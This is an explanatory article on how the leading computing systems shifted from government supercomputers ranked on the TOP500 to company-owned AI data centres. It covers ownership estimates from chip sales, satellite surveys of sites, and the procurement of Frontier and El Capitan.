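# The shift of frontier AI computing from government supercomputer centres to company data centres since 2022

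## Supercomputers, how they are ranked, and who ran the leading ones before 2022

A supercomputer consists of many processors joined by a fast network so they can work on one problem together. From 1993, when a worldwide ranking began, until about 2022, the most powerful known supercomputers were in national laboratories and state-funded research centres, where scientists used them to simulate such things as nuclear weapons, the climate and molecules. Since then, companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) have built far larger systems, and a handful of cloud providers own most of them. How far governments have lost the lead depends partly on how one measures speed and partly on what counts as running a supercomputer.

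### One machine or many servers

The National Research Council's *Getting Up to Speed* (2005), a study for the US Department of Energy, defines a supercomputer as a system whose sustained performance on demanding problems is close to the best currently achievable. The threshold therefore rises as computers get faster, and an ordinary laptop today is faster than the machine that topped the first ranking in 1993.

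A supercomputer consists of processors, memory, equipment for moving data in and out, and the interconnect, which is the network between the processors. The interconnect does the most to make these parts work as one machine. In a weather forecast, for example, the program divides the atmosphere into blocks and gives each processor one block. After every small step of simulated time, each processor needs the new pressures and temperatures along the edges of its neighbours' blocks before it can continue. If those numbers arrive late, thousands of processors sit idle.

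A data centre full of separate servers does a different job from a supercomputer. In *Warehouse-Scale Computing* (2011), the Google engineer Luiz André Barroso described the company's facilities as clusters of several thousand low-end or mid-range servers, with 40 to 80 in each rack. A processor there could read its own memory at more than 10 gigabytes per second, but reaching memory attached to another processor in the building might be orders of magnitude slower. This delay is acceptable for web search because each server does heavy work by itself and exchanges comparatively little data with the others. Doubling the number of servers lets a company answer about twice as many queries, but it does not halve the time needed to finish a weather forecast.

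Supercomputers and data-centre systems are not perfectly distinct, since both now use much the same mass-produced parts. In *Reinventing High Performance Computing*, Reed, Gannon and Dongarra (2022) counted 240 of the 500 ranked supercomputers that used gigabit Ethernet, an ordinary office and data-centre technology, to connect their nodes.

### Speed, precision and AI chips

The usual measure of computing speed is FLOP/s, the number of arithmetic operations on decimal numbers per second. Each larger unit is a thousand times the one before: gigaflop/s (10^9), teraflop/s (10^12), petaflop/s (10^15), exaflop/s (10^18).

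A figure in FLOP/s means little without the precision, which is the number of bits (binary digits) the computer uses to store each number. The common 16-bit format stores one third as 0.33325, while the 64-bit format is accurate to about sixteen digits. The 16-bit format holds 11 significant binary digits, so above 2,048 it can store only even numbers. The sum 2,048 + 1 rounds back to 2,048, and a program that keeps adding 1 stays at 2,048. In the 64-bit format, this happens only at about 9 × 10^15.

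Rounding errors can build up when a physical simulation adds small changes millions of times, so scientists mostly use 64 bits for each number. An AI model is a very large collection of adjustable numbers that need only be roughly right, so 16 bits or fewer per number are usually enough. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so the same chip can process many more of them each second.

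An AI chip is a processor specialised for AI computation. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) identifies AI chips by three features: support for low-precision number formats, circuits dedicated to multiplying matrices (rectangular tables of numbers), and memory with very high bandwidth. The best-known families are Nvidia's graphics processors (GPUs), Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. An AI supercomputer, which many sources call a GPU cluster, is a supercomputer that is built from such chips and can train large AI models.

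Training produces a model by processing enormous amounts of data and adjusting the model's numbers a little at each step. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. In a large training run, the chips must keep exchanging their adjustments, so training needs a fast interconnect, as weather forecasting does. Inference is more like web search. One user's request rarely depends on another's, so a company can spread requests over many smaller groups of chips. The companies that train the most capable models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are called frontier developers, and they need computing for both training and inference.

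Because AI supercomputers use different chips, analysts often convert their computing power into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would match it. The result depends on which H100 speed is used for the comparison. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of these systems, divides a machine's highest theoretical speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits by the H100's 8-bit speed. Frontier, the US government machine that took first place in the ranking in 2022, has 37,632 AMD chips, which equal 7,283 H100s by this method. Dividing by the H100's 16-bit speed, which is half as high, gives about 14,600. Epoch AI advises treating the figure as a rough guide to size and considers it less reliable for machines from before about 2021.

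### Linpack and the TOP500

The supercomputer that counts as the world's fastest is the one at the top of the TOP500, a list published every June and November since 1993. The list ranks machines by their speed on Linpack, a program that solves a large system of linear equations at 64-bit precision. Solving *n* equations in *n* unknowns takes about (2/3)*n*³ operations by the standard method, and the speed is that count divided by the running time. BlueGene/L, an IBM machine that came first in November 2004, solved a system of 933,887 equations at 70.72 teraflop/s, according to the TOP500 database. That is about 5.4 × 10^17 operations in a little over two hours.

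Linpack measures a machine's actual speed, whereas most figures for AI supercomputers are calculated by multiplying the number of chips by the speed their maker advertises. But Linpack overstates how fast a machine will run many scientific programs. In the 2016 talk *International HPC Activities*, Jack Dongarra, a founder of the list, reported that China's Sunway TaihuLight reached 74% of its theoretical peak on Linpack and 0.3% on HPCG, a second test that moves data more like many scientific programs do.

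A machine is exascale if it performs at least 10^18 operations per second at 64-bit precision. TOP500's *November 2025* (2025) lists four machines that have passed that mark on Linpack, three at US national laboratories and one at a public centre in Germany. Frontier scored 1.35 exaflop/s on Linpack, but its theoretical 16-bit speed is about 14 exaflop/s, so comparing a company's 16-bit figure with a government machine's Linpack score exaggerates the company's relative speed roughly tenfold.

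Submission is voluntary, so a machine whose owner stays silent does not appear at all.

### The first-ranked machines, 1993 to 2021

Nineteen machines held first place on the 58 TOP500 lists from June 1993 to November 2021. The table is based on the TOP500's profiles of these machines. It shows the score each machine had when it first reached the top, except for Fugaku, for which it shows a later score.

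| Lists in first place | Machine | Linpack score | Host |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jun 1993 | CM-5 | 59.7 gigaflop/s | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US |
| Nov 1993; Nov 1994–Nov 1995 | Numerical Wind Tunnel | 124.2 gigaflop/s | National Aerospace Laboratory, Japan |
| Jun 1994 | Paragon XP/S 140 | 143.4 gigaflop/s | Sandia National Laboratories, US |
| Jun 1996 | SR2201 | 232.4 gigaflop/s | University of Tokyo, Japan |
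| Nov 1996 | CP-PACS | 368.2 gigaflop/s | University of Tsukuba, Japan |
| Jun 1997–Jun 2000 | ASCI Red | 1.07 teraflop/s | Sandia National Laboratories, US |
| Nov 2000–Nov 2001 | ASCI White | 4.9 teraflop/s | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US |
| Jun 2002–Jun 2004 | Earth Simulator | 35.9 teraflop/s | Earth Simulator Center, Japan |
| Nov 2004–Nov 2007 | BlueGene/L | 70.7 teraflop/s | IBM Rochester, then Lawrence Livermore, US |
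| Jun 2008–Jun 2009 | Roadrunner | 1.03 petaflop/s | Los Alamos National Laboratory, US |
| Nov 2009–Jun 2010 | Jaguar | 1.76 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US |
| Nov 2010 | Tianhe-1A | 2.57 petaflop/s | National Supercomputer Center in Tianjin, China |
| Jun–Nov 2011 | K computer | 8.16 petaflop/s | RIKEN, Japan |
| Jun 2012 | Sequoia | 16.3 petaflop/s | Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, US |
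| Nov 2012 | Titan | 17.6 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US |
| Jun 2013–Nov 2015 | Tianhe-2 | 33.9 petaflop/s | National Supercomputer Center in Guangzhou, China |
| Jun 2016–Nov 2017 | Sunway TaihuLight | 93.0 petaflop/s | National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, China |
| Jun 2018–Nov 2019 | Summit | 122.3 petaflop/s | Oak Ridge National Laboratory, US |
| Jun 2020–Nov 2021 | Fugaku | 442 petaflop/s | RIKEN, Japan |

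All ten American machines went to Department of Energy laboratories. Seven went to Los Alamos, Sandia and Livermore, the three that design and maintain nuclear weapons. The department owns the laboratories and hires contractors, including universities and companies, to manage them day to day. Of the six Japanese machines, two went to RIKEN, a large state-funded research institute, and one each to a national aerospace laboratory, two national universities and the Earth Simulator Center. Reed and colleagues estimate that Japan spent about $500 million on the Earth Simulator and its building.

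China's three leading supercomputers went to national supercomputing centres, in which several levels of government had a share. According to Dongarra, a joint team of Tsinghua University, the city of Wuxi and Jiangsu Province hosted TaihuLight, which cost 1.8 billion yuan (about $280 million), including the building and software.

Six companies built most of the machines in the table: IBM, Cray, Intel, Fujitsu, Hitachi and NEC. In China, however, the lead builders were state bodies: a defence university and a national research centre.

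BlueGene/L is the one possible exception to this pattern. It was a Department of Energy machine, according to TOP500's *Highlights* (2004), but it took first place in November 2004 while IBM was still assembling and testing it at an IBM plant in Rochester, Minnesota. A TOP500 site record therefore credits an IBM site in Rochester with rank 1 for that month. *Highlights* also announces the machine's coming move to Livermore, where it stayed at the top, with upgrades, until the end of 2007.

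Roadrunner's record run also took place at an IBM plant, in Poughkeepsie, New York, in late May 2008. According to IBM's *Breaking the petaflop barrier*, twenty-one tractor trailers then took it to Los Alamos, where it was used for work on the reliability of the nuclear stockpile. Tianhe-2 topped the June 2013 list months before its move to Guangzhou, though its builder was itself part of the Chinese state. In all three cases the manufacturer was testing a machine meant for a public customer.

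### Why governments were the buyers

The United States government funded leading supercomputers mainly because it had stopped underground nuclear tests and needed another way to know whether ageing warheads would still work. The ASCI programme, which gave ASCI Red and ASCI White their names, supplied the simulations. According to the TOP500, it also opened up a completely new source of funds. Thomas D'Agostino, then head of the agency in charge of the warheads, gave the same reason for Roadrunner in ADTmag's *IBM Computer Achieves Petaflop Performance* (2008): "We have stopped underground nuclear testing."

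Japan had no such mission. Reed and colleagues point out that its governments had to justify supercomputers by their benefit to the economy and society, and that the Earth Simulator was used to study climate and earthquakes and was open to foreign researchers. It makes sense for governments everywhere to pay for weather, climate and basic science, because a firm that paid for a better climate model could keep very little of the gain.

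Prestige also mattered. When the Earth Simulator proved almost five times as fast as the best American machine, Dongarra told the *New York Times*, "In some sense we have a Computenik on our hands", a play on the Soviet satellite Sputnik. Congress and several agencies began asking how to regain the lead, according to the National Research Council. Eleven years later, the chief designer of Tianhe-2 spoke of its strategic importance for the country's "comprehensive national strength", as reported in Sun Yat-sen University's *Tianhe-2 becomes the world's fastest supercomputer and will enter SYSU East Campus* (2013).

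There was little commercial demand at this scale. The National Academies' *The Role of Government in Supercomputing*, part of a 2003 interim report, cites an industry analyst's estimate that the US government spent $700 million to $800 million a year in a high-end market of about $1 billion. The report's committee found that public money had bought most supercomputers in the United States, Japan and elsewhere, and had "no evidence that this pattern is likely to change in the foreseeable future." The final report, two years later, added that the US government accounted for about 80% of 2003 sales at Cray, the best-known specialist manufacturer, and concluded that market forces alone would not drive the technology forward. The National Research Council was writing at the request of two government programmes that bought supercomputers, so the finding that governments must keep paying for them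 would have suited its sponsors. But the sales figures and the ranking both support it. In TOP500's *Highlights* (2008), the highest-ranked industrial customer was the French oil company Total, in tenth place.

Companies also used supercomputers, but smaller ones. By 2016 they used around half of the 500 ranked machines, according to Dongarra's figures. The machine ranked last in June 2016 belonged to a Chinese internet company and was about 325 times slower than TaihuLight.

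Meanwhile the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle that run very large data centres worldwide, were accumulating far more servers than any laboratory. Barroso wrote in 2011 that the computing equipment in one such data centre could need more than 10 megawatts. This figure is the data centre's IT power, the electricity its computers can draw, excluding cooling and other losses. The K computer, which ranked first that year, drew 12.7 megawatts. A single company building could therefore use about as much electricity as the world's top supercomputer, and Google had several such buildings. Their thousands of servers worked mostly independently, however, and would not have achieved a competitive Linpack score. By March 2022, Reed and colleagues were warning that the cloud companies' systems were far larger than those used for science.

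### Two versions of a belief

Because of this history, many people believe that only national governments run world-leading supercomputers. This can mean that only governments are able to run them, because nobody else has the money, patience or expertise, or merely that nobody else does. A single leading machine run by a company would disprove both versions. A long period without one supports the second version but doesn't settle whether companies could run one.

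The evidence for the years before 2022 supports the factual version well. All nineteen machines served public institutions. The ranking is voluntary, so it could have missed a faster company machine. But Pilz and colleagues, who did not rely on Linpack and also searched company announcements and news reports, found that the leading AI supercomputer in 2019 was Summit, at Oak Ridge. Their coverage of Google's own chips is poor, so some doubt remains.

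Companies lacked a use for one giant machine that would earn back its cost. There was always less reason to think they lacked the ability to build one, since they built most of the supercomputers and Google could fill a building with 10 megawatts of equipment. The National Research Council likewise based its case for public funding mostly on a lack of demand, so that case would hold only until the demand appeared.

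There is a further difficulty in the word "run", which covers several relations that need not go together. Four questions separate them:

- **Who pays?** This includes the capital expenditure, meaning the spending on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment, and also any rent or fees that cover it later.
- **Who owns the hardware?** Epoch AI notes that this party can differ from the owner of the data centre around it, and from a customer with a long-term lease on the machine.
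- **Who operates it?** The operator keeps the system working and controls access to it.
- **Who uses it?** The user is the party whose work the machine does.

Even within one state, several organisations can share responsibility for a supercomputer, as they did for Tianhe-2. The Ministry of Science and Technology's 863 Program supplied much of the money and local governments matched it, according to *The Tianhe-2 Supercomputer* (Tsay, 2013), which gives a reported cost of 2.4 billion yuan, or about $390 million. The National University of Defense Technology built the machine with Inspur, a Chinese computer company. *China bytes back with fastest computer* (Pu, 2013) reported that the Guangzhou centre that received it grew out of an agreement between the province, the city, the defence university and Sun Yat-sen University. The planned uses ranged from medical research and climate modelling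 to government security. Apart from Inspur and some industrial users, every party was public, so it was not very misleading to say that "China" ran Tianhe-2. When one company owns a machine and another rents it, naming only the country could hide who runs it.

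## How much AI computing power companies and governments own

Nobody publishes a complete list of the world's AI supercomputers and their owners, so researchers have to estimate how much AI computing power companies and governments own. They can add up the machines that owners have announced, work out who bought the chips that manufacturers sold, or measure individual sites using satellite images and permits. All three methods indicate that companies own far more than governments, but each has errors that bias the result.

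### Counting announced machines

In April 2025 Pilz and colleagues published a dataset of 501 AI supercomputers from 2019 to 2025. They ran automated Google searches for phrases such as "AI supercomputer" and "GPU cluster", each covering a twelve-day period, and found more than 20,000 web pages. A language model extracted the names and chip counts of about 2,500 possible machines, which the researchers checked by hand. They also took machines from the TOP500, whose entries often give the number of accelerator cores. Dividing that number by the cores per chip gives the chip count. Two Chinese-language analysts searched for systems in China and Hong Kong.

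A machine qualified if it stood on a single campus and, when it started operating, had at least 1% of the speed of the leading AI supercomputer. The researchers classed it as private if a company owned it, public if a government body or university did, and mixed if it had owners of both kinds or if a government had supplied more than 25% of the funding for a private project. These labels don't depend on who uses the machine, so a cluster that a ministry rents from a cloud company counts as private.

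The private share of the computing power in the dataset, measured by 16-bit speed, rose from a little under 40% in 2019 to about 80% in 2025. The public share fell from about 60% to about 15%, and mixed public-private machines made up the rest. The private share in 2025 was about 85% when measured by each machine's best speed at 32, 16 or 8 bits.

The dataset covers only 10 to 20% of the AI computing power that existed in early 2025, based on public estimates of chip production and company purchases. It includes between 20% and 37% of Nvidia's H100s but less than 4% of Google's TPUs, and about 43% of Meta's reported H100s but none of Apple's. With so much missing, adding a single large machine could shift the shares noticeably.

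Most of the machines missing from the data are probably private, because governments usually announce their supercomputers, whereas cloud companies have little reason to tell competitors how many they have. The true private share in 2025 was therefore probably higher than 80%. Secret government machines would lower that share, though sales figures limit how large they could be.

### When companies overtook governments

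According to Pilz and colleagues, the leading company systems became 2.7 times faster each year between 2019 and March 2025, and the leading public systems 1.9 times faster. At those rates, speed doubled about every eight months for company systems and every thirteen for public ones. The 90% confidence intervals, 2.5 to 2.9 and 1.6 to 2.2, do not overlap. The company systems gained more speed from additional chips than from faster ones, as the number of chips grew by a factor of 1.8 a year and the speed of each chip by a factor of 1.5.

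Public machines started far ahead, so companies took several years to catch up. The table lists the leading AI supercomputer at each date in the study.

| Date | Leading system | Owner | 16-bit speed | AI chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2019, June 2020 | Summit | US government | 3.46 exaflop/s | 28,000 | 13 MW |
| June 2021 | Sunway OceanLight | Chinese state | 5.95 exaflop/s | 108,000 | not known |
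| June 2022, June 2023 | Frontier | US government | 14.4 exaflop/s | 38,000 | 40 MW |
| June 2024 | GenAI 2024a | Meta | 24.3 exaflop/s | 25,000 | 40 MW |
| March 2025 | Colossus | xAI | 198 exaflop/s | 200,000 | 300 MW |

Frontier still led in June 2023 and a Meta cluster led in June 2024, so on this evidence a company took the lead between those dates. By March 2025, Colossus, owned by Elon Musk's company xAI, was about eight times as fast as the Meta cluster.

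The true date could well be earlier, mainly because of Google. Epoch AI later estimated that a Google site in Papillion, Nebraska, had the computing power of 80,000 H100s by August 2024, more than three times that of the Meta cluster. If Google had even a quarter of this running by early 2023, it was already ahead of Frontier. The date also depends on the numerical precision used to compare machines. Microsoft's 2023 machine Eagle had a theoretical 8-bit speed of about 29 exaflop/s. Frontier's chips are no faster at 8 bits than at 16, so Eagle was twice as fast as Frontier at 8 bits and about equal to it at 16. A later date is harder to support, because it would require an unreported public AI supercomputer faster than Meta's.

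A footnote in the study misprints Summit's speed as 3.5 × 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times the figure in the table. Summit had 27,648 Nvidia V100 chips, each with a peak 16-bit speed of 125 teraflop/s, for a total of 3.46 × 10^18 FLOP/s, which matches the table. The study's claim that Colossus was more than 50 times as fast as Summit is true only with the table's figure.

### Checking the growth rates against the shares

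The growth rates above are for the leading machines. For all the machines in the dataset together, Epoch AI gives growth of 2.7 times a year for private owners and 1.8 times for public ones. These rates ought to reproduce the change in shares. Suppose that companies had 40 units of computing power in 2019 and public bodies had 60. Six years later they would have:

Companies: 40 × 2.7^6 ≈ 40 × 387 ≈ 15,500

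Public bodies: 60 × 1.8^6 ≈ 60 × 34 ≈ 2,040

Companies would then hold 15,500 of 17,540 units, or about 88%, while the reported share is 80%.

Part of the difference arises because the calculation ignores the mixed machines. Without them, the reported shares of 80% private and 15% public give companies 84% (80/95). Six years of compounding also magnify rounding errors. Rates of 2.66 and 1.84 would round to the same published figures but give 86%. In addition, a growth rate usually describes a line fitted through many points, which need not pass exactly through the first and last. If public computing power had grown 2.0 times a year instead of 1.8, the calculated share would have been 80%. The rates therefore show that companies' share rose quickly, but they are not precise enough to calculate that share to within a few percentage points.

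### Estimating ownership from chip sales

Epoch AI estimates that the five hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The estimate uses sales figures, which include chips in machines that nobody has announced. It covers chips from Nvidia, Google, AMD, Huawei and Amazon, converted into H100-equivalents at 8-bit precision.

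Epoch AI first estimates how many chips each manufacturer sold, mostly from its revenue and average prices. It then divides Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the total, among their buyers. Nvidia tells investors that its largest cloud customers account for about half of its data-centre revenue. Analysts' estimates for 2024 imply that about 21% of that revenue came from Microsoft, 11% from Meta, and 8% each from Amazon and Google. Epoch AI checks these shares against the buyers' capital expenditure. Meta's capital expenditure grew so fast in 2025 that keeping its share at 11% would have meant it spent a shrinking part of its budget on Nvidia chips during an AI boom. Epoch AI therefore raised Meta's share to about 13%.

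Hyperscalers also get more chips for their money than other buyers. Suppose a chip normally costs $100, and hyperscalers make half of all purchases at a 10% discount. They pay $90 while the average price is $95, so they get about 1.06 times as many chips per dollar as the average buyer. After this adjustment, they own around 60% of the computing power from Nvidia chips. Their share reaches 71% when other chips are included, because Google keeps its TPUs and Amazon keeps its Trainium chips, at least through 2025.

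The estimate does not count governments separately, but it does give an upper limit on their share. Manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. CoreWeave, a cloud company that specialises in AI, owned about 850,000 of these and xAI about 550,000, together 7% of the total. Excluding these two companies and the hyperscalers, the rest of the world owned about 22%, a share that covers Chinese companies, dozens of smaller cloud providers, universities and all governments. Nvidia attributes 15% of its 2025 data-centre revenue to "sovereign AI", meaning projects that strengthen the AI capabilities of countries other than the United States. Governments generally promote these projects, but companies own them.

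Epoch AI may have overestimated the hyperscalers' share. It counts chips once Nvidia sells them, often to firms that assemble servers, so some may not have reached the hyperscalers yet. It also estimates that smugglers took between 300,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China in 2024 and 2025, and assumes that none of these came out of the hyperscalers' purchases. Any that did would lower the hyperscalers' share. Epoch AI leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves, and including them would raise it.

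The eight-point rise in the hyperscalers' share is less certain than the share itself. The TPU data begin only in 2023, so they omit older Google chips that would have raised that share in early 2024. Epoch AI initially estimated that the share had risen from about 60% to about two-thirds, so differences of a few points mean little.

### Who uses the chips

The companies that own most of the chips are often not the ones that use them. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and rent the rest from companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. Google and Meta own their chips, but their frontier AI laboratories get only some of them. Google has said that about half of its machine-learning computing goes to its cloud business, which rents it out or runs AI models for business customers. Meta needs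 much of its computing power to choose which posts and advertisements people see.

In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimated that the five best-supplied frontier developers together had probably used less than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. The rest went to smaller developers, recommendation systems, image and video generation, robotics, biology and other work. In September Epoch AI published newer estimates for the same date, in H100-equivalents:

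| Developer | Median estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

The medians for the five developers add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents. Their share of the world total depends on how many of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were already running. If installation takes three months, about 16 million were running, and the five developers used 38% of them. If it takes six months, only 12 million were running, and the share rises to 51%. Six months seems long, since CoreWeave reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months and had cut this to weeks by the end of the year. The five developers therefore probably used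 under half of the running total, but the margin is not large.

The figure for OpenAI is the best supported, because the company has disclosed that its data centres had 0.2 gigawatts of power at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to estimate a company's chips from its power capacity. Suppose OpenAI added 100 megawatts in a year when Nvidia sold equal numbers of two chips, one needing 1,500 watts with its supporting equipment and the other 1,000. The first chip would account for 60% of the power needed to run all the chips sold, so OpenAI probably used 60 megawatts for that chip and 40 for the other. As a check, the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 would have rented about 1.64 million H100-equivalents, close to the 1.74 million that the power figures suggest.

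The evidence for Anthropic is weaker. The main source is a memo to investors in which OpenAI, a competitor, put Anthropic's capacity at 1.4 gigawatts, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Cheaper chips or rapid growth late in the year might explain the difference, or the memo's estimate might be too high.

The estimates also leave out the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for Microsoft's own customers, so they may understate OpenAI's use by up to a quarter. They do include the equivalent chips at Anthropic's cloud partners. The estimates cover only these five developers, so they exclude government use, and a government agency that rents from a cloud company is not an owner either.

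### Measuring sites from satellite images

Epoch AI estimates the size of individual sites from satellite images, permits and company statements, because sales figures give only a company's total. AI chips produce so much heat that the cooling equipment usually has to stand around the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph it. This equipment, along with rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, distinguishes an AI data centre from a warehouse or factory.

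The type of cooling unit and the number and size of its fans indicate how much heat it can remove. From this Epoch AI calculates the site's IT power:

IT power = capacity of one cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The overhead exists because the cooling system also removes heat from lights and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, satellite images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model gives them a total cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit for the same building lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons a minute, which is about 212 megawatts of cooling by the standard conversion.

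If the number of chips is known, a better way to estimate power is to multiply that number by the power a server needs for each chip, then add 14% for other computing equipment. For 100,000 H100s at 1,275 watts each, this gives about 145 megawatts. But companies rarely disclose the number of chips, so Epoch AI usually estimates the power from the cooling equipment, assumes that the site holds the kind of chip its owner was buying about three months earlier, and calculates how many of those chips the power could supply.

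Permits help show how large a site will become. Data centres normally need an air-quality permit for their diesel generators, and the permit documents give the number and size of the generators. The generators can often carry the site's full load, but at the largest sites they sometimes cover much less, so an estimate based on generators alone may be too low.

Epoch AI expects about 80% of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Misidentified equipment can make an estimate far too high. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, Epoch AI first mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, which is impossible for a building of that size. Amazon's standard buildings are easy to underestimate because they can hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling equipment outside.

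The survey also misses many smaller sites. On 3 December 2026 it covered an estimated 46% of the world's working AI computing power (90% interval: 30% to 79%), so the sum of its sites understates the world total. The missing sites affect the ranking of the largest ones much less, although Epoch AI has searched most thoroughly in the United States and could have missed a large site elsewhere.

The methods are not fully independent. Epoch AI uses its ownership estimates to guess which chips a site contains, and its site estimates to count xAI's chips. Three of the 2025 study's four authors were also affiliated with Epoch AI. The agreement between the results is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if separate groups had produced them.

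### The largest sites in November 2026

In late November 2026, Epoch AI ranked the Colossus 2 data centre in Memphis first by both IT power and computing power. Its owner is listed as SpaceXAI because xAI is now part of Musk's rocket company, SpaceX. The list of users comes from Epoch AI's mid-2026 data.

| Site | Hardware owner | Users | IT power | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2 | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 MW | 1,475,000 |
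| New Carlisle | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 MW | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 MW | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Meta | Meta | 676 MW | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 MW | 769,000 |

Other pages rank the data centres differently, partly because they are older. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), last updated on 6 November, puts New Carlisle first with 1,037 megawatts and Colossus 2 second with 946. New Carlisle took the lead on 19 October, when its estimated power rose from 910 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*. It lost the lead when the estimate for Colossus 2 rose to 1,246 megawatts.

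The ranking also depends on the measure. New Carlisle is second by electrical power but third by computing power, because Amazon's Trainium2 chips do less computation per watt than Nvidia's newest. New Carlisle has about 790 H100-equivalents per megawatt, compared with about 1,180 at Colossus 2 and about 1,240 at Abilene. Colossus 2 therefore already ranked first by computing power in early November, when New Carlisle ranked first by electrical power.

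Colossus 2 has 20% more electrical power than New Carlisle, but this lead is uncertain because it is well within the usual error. Colossus 2 also has 45% more computing power than Abilene, and this estimate is more reliable because Colossus 2's owner has disclosed its chip types and numbers.

A company owns the site with the most AI computing power. Since August 2024, the record has passed between Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Epoch AI finds that the record has doubled about every seven months.

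A site may not work as a single supercomputer, however. Epoch AI groups together buildings up to about 10 kilometres apart, whether or not a network connects them, and a company may divide a site among several jobs. The ranking can therefore exaggerate the size of the largest single machine, but probably not by enough to put a government ahead. The largest known public AI supercomputer in March 2025 was El Capitan, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory. Pilz and colleagues put its speed at 22% of the original Colossus's, or about 44,000 H100-equivalents. If only a tenth of Colossus 2 worked as one machine, it would still be more than three times as powerful as El Capitan.

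## Frontier and El Capitan: how the US government builds a leading supercomputer

The US government bought its two fastest supercomputers, Frontier and El Capitan, through a single request that it sent to manufacturers in April 2018. Frontier opened to all its users five years later, and El Capitan began classified work almost seven years after the request. Frontier led the TOP500 from June 2022 and El Capitan from November 2024, until a Chinese machine overtook both in June 2026. The speed and power figures below come from TOP500 (2026).

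| | Frontier | El Capitan |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory | Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Lawrence Livermore, California |
| Request for proposals | 9 April 2018 | 9 April 2018 |
| Contract announced | 7 May 2019 | 13 August 2019 |
| Delivery of main hardware | September–October 2021 | March–May 2024 |
| Formal acceptance | December 2022 | October 2024 |
| Start of intended use | April 2023 | March 2025 |
| Chips | AMD MI250X, plus separate AMD central processors | AMD MI300A, which combines both kinds of processor |
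| Linpack score | 1.353 exaflop/s | 1.809 exaflop/s |
| Theoretical 64-bit peak | 2.06 exaflop/s | 2.82 exaflop/s |
| Power | 24.6 MW | 29.7 MW |
| Approximate price | $600 million | $600 million |

### One request, two contracts

The request came from three Department of Energy laboratories, Oak Ridge, Argonne and Lawrence Livermore, which buy their largest machines together under the name CORAL. In an earlier round, for machines due in 2017 and 2018, the Department of Energy (2014) expected joint buying to reduce the number of requests that manufacturers had to answer. Joint buying also let the laboratories pool development money and share expertise.

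In February 2018 Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2018) announced that the new request would cover both the machines and "non-recurring engineering", the design work that a manufacturer does once for a particular buyer. According to the Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Rick Perry Announces $1.8 Billion Initiative for New Supercomputers* (2018), the request was for at least two machines at $400 million to $600 million each, if Congress provided the money. The department's Office of Science, which funds civilian research, shared the cost with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge of nuclear warheads.

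Cray won both contracts. The Next Platform pointed out that Cray beat IBM, which had built Livermore's existing machine, Sierra. The company was also supplying hardware for Argonne's exascale machine, so the first three American exascale systems depended on one manufacturer. Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) bought Cray later in 2019.

Government money had influenced the hardware long before the request. In 2007 DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, asked a working group whether anyone could build an exascale machine by about 2015. *Frontier* (2023), a paper on the machine's architecture, explains how the group arrived at a limit of 20 megawatts. A supercomputer then cost about $100 million and lasted five years, or $20 million a year, and a megawatt of electricity cost about $1 million a year. Above 20 megawatts, the machine would cost more to power than to buy. The group estimated that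 its designs would need 68 to 155 megawatts.

The department then paid manufacturers to develop better parts, through programmes such as PathForward, before choosing a supplier. Si Hammond, who represented the government on PathForward, said in the Exascale Computing Project's *"Forward" Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* that the return was "getting technology to mature and become available as products much sooner". Frontier's contract included more development money, which AnandTech's *US Dept. of Energy Announces Frontier Supercomputer* puts at $100 million, on top of over $500 million for the system. AMD designed a central processor specifically for Frontier, and each of the two chips in its MI250X was twice as fast at 64-bit arithmetic as the previous model. Frontier uses about 18 megawatts per exaflop/s on Linpack, within the working group's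 limit.

The government deserves only part of the credit for this, because graphics processors came from the video game industry. Oak Ridge had planned to use an Intel chip in Titan, its leading machine of 2012, and switched to graphics processors only after Intel cancelled the design.

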